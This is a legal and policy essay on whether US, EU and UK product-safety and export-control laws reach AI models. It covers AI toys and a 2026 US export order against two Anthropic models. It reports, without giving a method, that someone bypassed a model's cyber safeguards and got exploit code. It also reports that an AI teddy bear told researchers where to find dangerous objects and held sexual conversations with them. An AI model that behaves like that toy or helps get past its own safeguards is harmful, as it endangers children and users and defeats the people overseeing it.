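The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent agency that sets safety standards and oversees recalls. Its jurisdiction depends largely on the definition of "consumer product", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. The term means "any article, or component part thereof" produced or distributed for sale to consumers, or for their personal use or enjoyment, at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The Act excludes goods that other agencies regulate, including cars,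 pesticides, aircraft, food, drugs and medical devices, but it does not exclude software.

A chatbot fits most of this definition. Many people use one at home, and the Act does not require that they bought it. Congress also included travelling fairground rides, which consumers use without owning. *AI-Relevant Regulation*, a short overview by a self-described amateur, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic list their models under "Product" on their websites. This is weak evidence, because banks also call mortgages products.

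The word "article" in the 1972 Act is hard to apply to an AI model. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court considered digital models of patients' teeth, which a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas for making dental aligners. The trade commission claimed power over the files under a statute on imported "articles", but the court held that the word meant material things. The case does not settle what the 1972 Act means, since it concerned a different statute and one judge dissented, though a developer fighting the CPSC would cite it. The CPSC could reply that the definition of a medical device also uses the word "article", and that the FDA has long regulated some software as a device.

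Consumers plainly use hosted chatbots but never receive the model. Model weights are closer to an article, because the developer delivers a copy that the recipient keeps. However, the Act excludes articles that consumers do not customarily buy or use, and the largest models need specialised hardware that few households own. A small model that runs on a laptop has a better chance of qualifying, although it is less likely to be dangerous.

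The toy is an article, however that term is read, and it is also a "children's product" if its maker intends it mainly for children of 12 or younger. Officials judge that intent partly by the maker's statements, the packaging and the advertising. *AI-Relevant Regulation* explains that a CPSC-approved laboratory must test a children's product before sale, and that the maker must retest it after any material change.

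It is less clear whether a model on a distant server is a "component part" of the toy. If it is, each new version of the model might count as a material change, and the maker might have to retest several times a year. If it is not, the laboratory can ignore the model. The practical difference is small at present because laboratories test only against existing safety rules. The federal toy standard covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and toxic materials, so a toy bear could meet every requirement and still tell a child how to light a match.

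The same gap would affect a chatbot even if a court accepted that it was a consumer product. Makers of general-use products have to certify them only where a safety rule applies, and they may do the testing themselves. No such rule covers chatbots, so the developer would not have to certify anything.

### Injury, reporting and recall

The developer's main duty would instead be to report problems. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the CPSC immediately about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency relies heavily on these reports because it is small, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*. It usually negotiates a recall with the company, but after a hearing it can order the company to repair or replace the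 product or refund the price. It can also go to court over an imminent hazard, and the statutory provision, published by GovInfo, lets a judge grant whatever relief is necessary to protect the public, including mandatory orders.

All these powers concern a "risk of injury", which the Act defines as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". The definition does not include damage to property or data. Even if OpenAI's research model had been a consumer product, the CPSC would therefore have had little basis for acting after the Hugging Face breach, which physically hurt nobody.

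Because of toys, the agency has had to explain where it thinks its powers end. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, reported on Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told researchers where to find dangerous objects and held sexually explicit conversations with them. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its usage policies. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then announced its return about ten days later, after what it called a rigorous review. OpenAI's terms of service let it cut off FoloToy without showing that the bear was defective.

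In January 2026, Senators Klobuchar, Cantwell and Markey wrote to the CPSC, urging it to act on AI in toys and asking what further authority it needed from Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*). The CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, sent a letter about AI toys on 13 February (CPSC, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman's Letters*) and gave his views in a speech to the toy industry three days later.

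In a speech, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026) claimed clear authority over physical injuries from toys that contain AI. He said he had seen no evidence that adding AI to toys had injured any child, and he reminded manufacturers of their duty to report harm. But he described the CPSC as "not a content regulator". In his view, it has no power over mental, emotional or psychological harm, or over physical harm not proximately caused by a product's "physical characteristics or operation".

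The first of these limits is defensible, although the Act's words do not settle it. Congress wrote "personal injury" and "illness" without adding "physical", and severe depression is ordinarily called an illness. Feldman defends the limit by saying that the agency has always taken the phrase to mean physical injury. Even after *Loper Bright*, that history would weaken a future chairman's case for including psychological harm.

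His second limit is more doubtful. Suppose a toy tells a four-year-old where the knives are, and the child gets cut by one. The wound is physical, and speaking is arguably part of how a talking toy operates. Feldman could answer that the knife, or the parent who left it within reach, caused the wound. But safety regulators often hold makers responsible for foreseeable accidents involving small children, which is why toys for toddlers may not have small parts. No court has had to decide this question for an AI toy.

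Other officials have turned to consumer-protection law or new legislation. In March 2026 two senators asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate how companies market AI toys, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026). Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* reports that New York has banned the sale of toys containing AI chatbots for five years, while California has imposed a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Parents warned to avoid risky AI toys* (2026) adds that a bill for a nationwide ban is before Congress. To enforce such bans, officials need to show only that a toy contains a prohibited chatbot, not that a conversation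 caused an injury.

### Why the substance statutes do not apply

Most dangerous-goods statutes define what they cover as some kind of physical matter. The Federal Hazardous Substances Act, which governs the labelling of household chemicals, covers any "substance or mixture of substances" with certain hazards (15 USC 1261). The Toxic Substances Control Act covers chemical substances "of a particular molecular identity". The federal law on transporting hazardous materials covers substances or materials that the Secretary of Transportation has designated as hazardous.

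Model weights do not meet the Toxic Substances Control Act's definition of a chemical substance, which requires a particular molecular identity. Someone can store the same weights on a magnetic disk or a memory chip, or send them down a cable as pulses of light, and the model will work identically afterwards, so it does not depend on any particular molecules. The EPA read the Act boldly when it treated living microbes as chemical substances, but it could at least point out that microbes are made of chemicals, and no comparable argument exists for weights because they are a list of numbers.

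The transport statute looks more promising because the Secretary can add goods to its list without going back to Congress. Before listing a material, however, the Secretary must find that transporting it in a particular amount and form may pose an unreasonable risk to health, safety or property. A disk of model weights is no more likely to poison or burn anyone in transit than a blank disk. The danger begins when somebody runs the model, and the transport rules were never meant to control running models. So even if a court read "material" to include data, it would still have trouble upholding a listing of model weights.

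These statutes do apply to parts of a talking toy. The transport rules cover its lithium battery, if it has one, and chemical law can restrict what goes into its plastic. Congress widened the Federal Hazardous Substances Act in 1969 to include toys that present an electrical, mechanical or thermal hazard. The Act's definition of a mechanical hazard lists dangers such as sharp edges and small parts, then adds any other aspect of a toy's design or manufacture that creates an unreasonable risk of personal injury or illness. A determined regulator could argue that this catch-all includes a dangerous conversation, but courts usually read such phrases in light of the examples before them.

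"Article", "item" and "product" leave more room for argument than "substance" because people use these words for things that others make and supply, often without thinking about what they are made of. A shop can sell the same game on a disc or as a download, and most customers would call both versions products but wouldn't call either a substance.

### Medical devices

The drug and device statute is the clearest example of an American safety law that covers software. It defines a device as an instrument, machine, contrivance or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. In 2016 Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition, such as keeping patient records and encouraging a healthy lifestyle, which implies that other software can be a device.

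Whether a model counts as a medical device then depends on its intended use. A model sold to detect tumours in X-rays is a device, whether customers download it or the company runs it on its own servers. A general chatbot usually is not, even though many customers ask about their symptoms, because the company does not offer it for diagnosis. The FDA can infer intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from the maker's advertising, as it did with cigarettes. A developer that trained its chatbot to give better diagnoses and publicized the results would therefore risk having the FDA treat it as a device.

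Even so, regulating a model as a medical device would address only one kind of harm. If the FDA did classify a frontier model as a device, it would examine whether the model was safe and effective for its medical use, but it would have no obvious reason under the statute to examine whether the model could hack into a bank.

### "Product" in the European Union

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, fills gaps left by the EU's more specific safety laws for consumer goods. It defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that someone supplies to consumers or that consumers are likely to use. The item may be supplied free of charge or as part of a service.

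Shortly before the Regulation took effect, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *AI sector has another EU law to think about* that it was unclear whether the Regulation covered standalone software, including AI. He thought legal disputes over the question might take years.

There are good arguments for including software. "Item" is a broader word than "article", and the EU's legislature did not add "tangible" or "physical". The words about free supply and services would suit a chatbot well. The Regulation's list of what companies and authorities should consider when they assess a product's safety also includes its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", which could easily describe an AI model.

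It could equally describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat, and the case against covering standalone software is at least as strong as the case for it. The EU expressly named software in its recent cybersecurity and product-liability laws, so its absence here may be deliberate. Several duties also assume a physical object. For instance, a manufacturer must put a batch or serial number and a postal address on the product, or on its packaging if they do not fit. A developer could display these details on a website, but that would mean adapting the rule. The recitals to the AI Act call the Regulation a safety net for AI systems "related to products", but this may refer only to AI inside physical goods, so it does not settle the question.

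If the EU's Court of Justice rules that the law covers software, the consequences would be wider than in the United States. A developer would have to analyse the risks before supplying a model to consumers, keep technical documentation, report serious accidents and offer remedies in a recall. Someone who changes a product "by physical or digital means" can also become its manufacturer, if the change affects safety in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A business that fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public might therefore take on the original developer's duties for the altered part. The rule does not apply to consumers who modify a product for their own use, so it would not cover someone who removes a model's restrictions at home.

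European law is also less firmly tied to physical injury. The Regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, refer to the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental well-being. A new EU toy regulation, which will apply from 2030, goes further and requires manufacturers of digital toys to consider children's mental health. A European official could therefore examine an AI toy that makes a child anxious or dependent, whereas Feldman believes his agency has no such power.

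### Software under the two British laws

Britain's General Product Safety Regulations 2005 implemented an older EU directive and remained in force after Brexit, though Northern Ireland follows the newer EU Regulation. The 2005 Regulations define "product" partly by repeating the word, as a product that is intended for consumers or that consumers are likely to use, so whether software counts depends on the word's ordinary meaning. Squire Patton Boggs' *Reconciling Artificial Intelligence (AI) With Product Safety Laws* points out that neither the EU's nor the UK's existing laws were designed for technologies that were unknown when the laws were conceived.

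The 2005 Regulations may not cover hosted chatbots, because they exclude equipment that service providers themselves use to supply a service to consumers. Lawmakers mainly had trains and fairground rides in mind, but the description also fits a provider's servers and, arguably, the model running on them. Downloadable weights avoid this exclusion because the developer gives the user a copy, though it is still debatable whether a file is a product at all.

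The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 sets few safety requirements itself, but gives ministers power to replace much of this law with regulations that reduce the risks products present. It defines a product as a tangible item, and widens product-safety law by allowing the regulations to cover intangible components such as software. Ministers could therefore set rules for the language model in a talking toy bear. They could not use the Act to regulate the same model when a customer reaches it through a website, because the model is then not a component of a tangible product.

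### The three forms compared

| Law and its key words | Hosted chatbot | Downloadable weights | Toy that uses a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act: "article" | Doubtful, because consumers never receive the model | Arguable for models that consumers run at home | Yes, though Feldman limits this to physical injury |
| US Federal Hazardous Substances Act: "substance", plus some toys | No | No | Only for electrical, mechanical or thermal hazards |
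| US hazardous-materials transport law: "substance or material" | No | No | Only for a lithium battery |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act: "chemical substance" | No | No | Only for the chemicals in its materials |
| US drug and device statute: "device" | Only if intended for a medical use | Only if intended for a medical use | Only if intended for a medical use |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation: "item" | Unresolved | Unresolved | Yes, alongside toy-safety law |
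| UK 2005 Regulations: "product" | Probably not, because of the exclusion for service equipment | Doubtful | Yes, alongside toy-safety law |
| UK 2025 Act: tangible item | No | No | Ministers may regulate it, including its software |

This pattern of coverage is unhelpful for addressing catastrophic risk. The laws cover the talking toy most securely, but it adds little to the danger of a cyber attack or an epidemic. Someone trying to cause either would use a hosted model or a copy of the weights, which the laws cover less securely.

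### What a regulator would still lack

Even if a court ruled that AI models count as an "article" or "item", an agency would still need people who understand frontier models. CPSC staff proposed a framework for assessing the safety of AI in consumer goods in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), but according to the report's cover, the commissioners had neither reviewed nor accepted it. Mary Boyle, then a commissioner, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* that the CPSC needed to build its capacity for technical analysis of products that incorporate AI.

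The agency has since shrunk. It had about 545 employees in the 2024 financial year, and its 2026 budget request, $135 million to cover thousands of types of product, would pay for 459. The administration has also proposed moving the CPSC's work into the health department, which would need an Act of Congress. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that some former staff feared the agency was weaker than ever. Feldman disagrees, and points to a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025. Both views may be right, because spotting a fake doll that could choke a child takes far less expertise than testing whether a model can build a working cyber attack.

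The CPSC also spent about a year with a single commissioner. President Trump removed the three Democratic members, including Boyle, in May 2025, and the other Republican, Douglas Dziak, resigned that August. Before Dziak left, he and Feldman voted to delegate nearly all of the commission's authority to the chairman. This gave companies another way to challenge the agency, since no court had ruled on the delegation when Mondaq described it. Two new commissioners restored the quorum on 8 September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

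These laws also do not cover harm before release, and more expertise would not close that gap. The 1972 Act covers products that companies sell, deliver into commerce or hold for sale. The EU and British laws likewise apply only when a company supplies something to consumers. None of them gives an inspector the right to examine a model that a developer trains and uses only within its own business, however capable the model is.

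Product-safety law is also harder to enforce against foreign sellers. Bacon cites a count of 1,500 AI toy companies in China. American law partly addresses this by treating importers as manufacturers too, which gives the CPSC someone it can regulate. This helps less when a family orders a toy directly from abroad, and hardly at all when someone downloads model weights from a foreign website.

### The Institute for Law & AI's survey

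American officials who want to oversee frontier models without new legislation have better options than product-safety law. The most thorough list is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, first published in 2024. The Institute, a legal research organisation, considered whether existing powers could support a system for tracking and licensing advanced chips, the training of frontier models, and their release. Its short answer was no, because a complete system would almost certainly need new legislation. It then ranked the powers that might do part of the job, and found five particularly promising:

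- The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers to report on their training runs, the security of their weights, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave.
- Export controls can require a licence before a company sends listed software or data abroad, or shows it to a foreign national in the United States. They generally do not apply to anything already published, so they are weak against openly available weights.
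- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. It exempts "informational materials", and it is uncertain whether weights count as such.
- Conditions on federal contracts and grants could require safety checks, but only from companies that want the government's money.
- The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. In some earlier cases about personal data, it reached settlements that made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data.

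Whether officials can use any of the five depends on who is trading with whom, who receives public money, or how a company treats its customers, not on whether a model is a physical thing. The five therefore avoid the argument over "article" and "substance", though each has its own limits.

The Institute was less optimistic about several laws on dangerous materials. The Atomic Energy Act controls information as well as uranium. It restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and the Institute thought an advanced model might work out such data from public sources. The Energy Department could in theory require permits for models likely to do this, but the Institute considered that somewhat unlikely, partly because a court might see it as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Under the federal programme that controls dangerous germs and toxins, the health department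 must prevent terrorists from getting access to them. A broad reading of that duty could cover a model that explains how to make one, but the Institute expected courts to reject a licensing system based on that duty alone.

The survey does not mention the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Toxic Substances Control Act or the transport statute. This is some evidence that they do not cover AI models, since the Institute deliberately included unlikely candidates such as copyright law and a 1934 emergency power to close radio stations. It is not conclusive, because the Institute was looking for ways to track and license models, whereas the CPSC mainly deals with products already on sale. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, also omits the CPSC from its more than 80 recommendations, but this is little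 evidence because the report covers only a sample of agencies.

Some of the survey's leading examples have since lost force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports under the Defense Production Act. The Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. *Loper Bright* has also made the more inventive readings of existing statutes riskier.

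Other developments support the Institute's ranking. The Institute thought new uses of export controls were likely in the near future, and in June 2026 the government applied them to two AI models. The FTC has also used its power to demand information for industry studies, which the Institute thought could help the government track AI development. Mondaq's *When An AI Teddy Bear Crosses The Line* reports that the agency opened a formal inquiry into chatbots marketed to children and teenagers. The FTC did not first have to establish that a chatbot is an article or that anyone had been physically injured.

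## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls on two models made by Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI had ranked these controls among the most promising existing powers over frontier models. The department relied on rules about sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Congress had not amended those rules to cover hosted models, so to apply them, officials had to treat a customer's use of a model as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

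### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the public version, had filters meant to block help with cyber attacks. Only a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems could use Mythos. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable with the government and received its approval to release the model, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

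Officials then learned of a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. They spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to press reports collected in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the safeguards and did not agree to withdraw the model.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil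 penalties if the company did not comply.

The letter left Americans free to use Fable and Mythos. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's staff met officials repeatedly over the next two weeks. The company also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order, writing that these efforts had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). Under the new terms, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to its own foreign employees, or to named organisations and their foreign employees.

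Fable stayed offline even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. This was understandable, because the government could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said the department did so because Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

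### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, gave the administration's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. In his letter, Lutnick instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain what the services would use them for.

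Anthropic considered the problem minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said that the bypass had turned up a few simple software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. The statement did not mention that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic had given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and all had produced the same demonstration.

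The public evidence supports Anthropic's account better than the government's. Anthropic named the models it had tested, so a competitor or security firm with the same report could check the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government published no technical evidence. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

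However, most of this evidence comes from a company that was losing customers while the order lasted. Safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one serious gap. If officials had classified evidence of such a gap, outsiders would not know.

### The provisions that Lutnick cited

The United States controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter may need a licence because an item is on a public control list or, for an unlisted item, because of who will receive it or what they will do with it.

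BIS can impose the second kind of requirement by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to propose a rule or invite public comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters typically concern particular customers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

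Lutnick cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, deals with exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is a poor basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. Lutnick could argue that anyone abroad might pass the models' answers to a hostile intelligence service, but the same is true of nearly everything the United States exports, so accepting that argument would remove the limit that the list of countries places on the provision.

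The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets an agency place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This suits a frontier model better. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the same section requires before identifying a technology as subject to control.

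A larger problem is that both provisions let the department require a licence for exports and transfers, but neither expands what counts as an export.

### Does answering a prompt export the model?

The regulations define an export partly as sending or taking an item out of the country. When a customer in Paris types a question, Anthropic's computers in the United States run the model and send back an answer, so the weights stay in the United States. Export-control lawyers told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access of this kind.

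The department needed the rule on deemed exports to cover foreigners inside the United States. For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled blueprints to an engineer who is an Indian citizen without permanent residence in the United States, the law treats the company as if it had exported the technology to India. The rule applies to any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, so whether it covers a foreigner using a model depends on whether answering a prompt releases the model.

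Giving someone the weights very probably counts as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. A control limited to weights would have made no difference to Anthropic's customers, who never receive them. It would have affected foreign employees who work on the model directly, and Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers needed to repair its safeguards.

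The department has not published its reasoning. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that it will argue from distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Stanford researchers used this method when they tried to recreate ChatGPT. If a laboratory can acquire a model's abilities by collecting its answers, supplying the answers looks much like supplying the technology. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, extract its models' capabilities by querying them systematically, and the government could quote those warnings in court.

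Three parts of existing export law count against this argument:

- In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Theoretical or potential access to technology is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology.
- Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly leaves out object code, although a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from one to the other.
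- BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In guidance quoted by WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

The object-code comparison is the cleverest of the three. A person with object code has the actual program, while a laboratory that distils a model gets only an imitation and never sees the weights. If handing over the program inside the United States is not a deemed export, it is hard to see how letting a model answer a question could be one. But the comparison does not help with customers abroad, because the object-code exclusion applies only to deemed exports. For the customer in Paris, Anthropic would have to rely on the treatment of cloud computing.

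The point about potential access is strong for ordinary users, but weaker for a laboratory that the government can show has been distilling the model, because extraction has then actually happened. Distillation also takes a great many queries. The risk of it might justify requiring a licence for bulk access, or for customers connected to particular laboratories. It is not enough to justify an order covering all foreigners, because a lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable to check some code is not copying the model.

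Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be an export, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This approach would avoid the question of whether the user had received the model, since the user plainly receives the answer. A Just Security analysis finds that frontier models can probably generate controlled information, but that the rules suit separate transfers between known parties better than unlimited answers to possibly anonymous users.

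This theory is more closely tied to the danger than the distillation argument is, but Lutnick's letter was not based on it. He restricted the two models by name and did not identify any kind of answer, or any controlled item that such answers would help someone make. Fable's filters already blocked most dangerous answers, so the theory would support a complete ban only if the filters were inadequate, which was disputed.

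Anthropic had a possible defence in an exception for software that a company has already made widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay considers it plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument, that customers never receive the model. If they don't, the company can hardly have published the model by giving them access.

Congress's actions suggest that export-control law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, but the bill has not become law. BIS had supported it, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. A court would not treat this history as decisive, since legislatures sometimes pass bills to confirm powers that an agency already has.

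BIS has since gone further without the bill. In November 2026 it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule aimed at companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of the rule. Even so, the rule is tied to a physical chip that somebody ships or holds, so it doesn't raise the question that the June order raised about the model itself.

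Rozenshtein called the legal framework for the June order "facially plausible", though he thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical and calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The sceptics have the stronger textual argument, at least for customers. The legal basis for Lutnick's order was strong only for the very few people who could handle the weights.

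### The control category for model weights

The government once had a rule written specifically for weights. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly covered exports of advanced chips but also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. The rule extended export controls to weights by adding a new category, rather than by interpreting existing ones to cover them. The category did not restrict openly published weights.

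In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, though many accounts date the end of category 4E091 from the May 2025 announcement. The document that rescinded the rule also set the new limits on remote access to chips, and in it BIS stated that it had never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the document removed 4E091 from the control list.

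In June 2026 the list still contained an entry for model weights, but reports of Lutnick's letter do not mention it. He would have had trouble relying on a rule that his own department had publicly disowned a year earlier. The entry would not have given him what he wanted anyway, because it covered weights and Anthropic's customers had only hosted access.

### Legion's lawsuit

The first legal challenge came from Legion, an American company that makes software for trial lawyers and had been using Fable to build its product. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small company in such a competitive field could not win back lost time.

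Legion argued that no statute gave the department the power it had used, and that the major-questions doctrine required clear permission from Congress. The second argument had recently gained force. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. The government could have replied that courts usually give the executive more room on national security, and that the order named only two models from one company.

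On 7 July, Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) that Legion had dropped its claims after the department lifted the order. No judge ruled on the claims, so the department can send a similar letter to another developer, which would have no precedent to rely on.

### Fast action without published criteria

The government could act quickly under the old regime. On a Friday afternoon, Anthropic lost permission to serve foreign users, and within hours nobody outside the company could use either model. This was possible partly because access to the models was hosted, and partly because BIS could send an "is informed" letter instead of writing a new rule, which takes agencies months or years.

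However, nationality was a strange basis for a safety measure. The letter's terms allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable but not a Canadian repairing a hospital's software. Both lost access only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A company with better identity checks would have kept serving Americans, including any who had learned how to get past the safeguards. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that they might also have to control indirect use, such as when an office program automatically sends a foreign employee's request to the model.

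The department published no standard for imposing or lifting the order. The four House members asked what evidence it had used, whether other public models had the same capability, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. According to CNA, when Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, but he did not say what test Fable had passed. The test cannot have required safeguards that nobody could get past, because Anthropic had said from the start that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant, and that it expected people to find more weaknesses in Fable.

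Officials had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic concedes that the industry has none, and it has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account of the June report, the score on the first criterion would have been close to zero, because weaker models could do the same things, but on Sacks's account it would have been high. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known what to test. Officials would still need to choose the score at which they act, and they should be wary of a scale written mainly by the companies it would apply to.

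Compliance with the undertakings that ended the episode is also hard to measure. An inspector could check whether Anthropic had reported malicious activity, but not whether it had done enough to detect risks. The undertakings work much like licence conditions, although the department never granted a licence. They also cover Anthropic's future models, which the June letter did not mention, and the threat to reimpose the controls gives Anthropic a strong reason to comply. The department therefore gained continuing influence over the company's releases through an order whose legal basis no court had examined.

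Without criteria, outsiders also could not tell whether the order was about safety. Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict, because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order, and some commentators suspected retaliation. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, thinks the suspicion is reasonable, but argues that even if the government's technical case was sound, it needed a trusted way to evaluate the claim. The government also had no option between inaction and a shutdown, such as ordering a repair within a fixed time.

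At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, in late June and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that let developers voluntarily offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing, but a request made while Anthropic's models were offline may have been difficult to refuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The arrangement disrupted far fewer people than the order against Anthropic, since nobody lost a model they were already using. It is also harder to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest.

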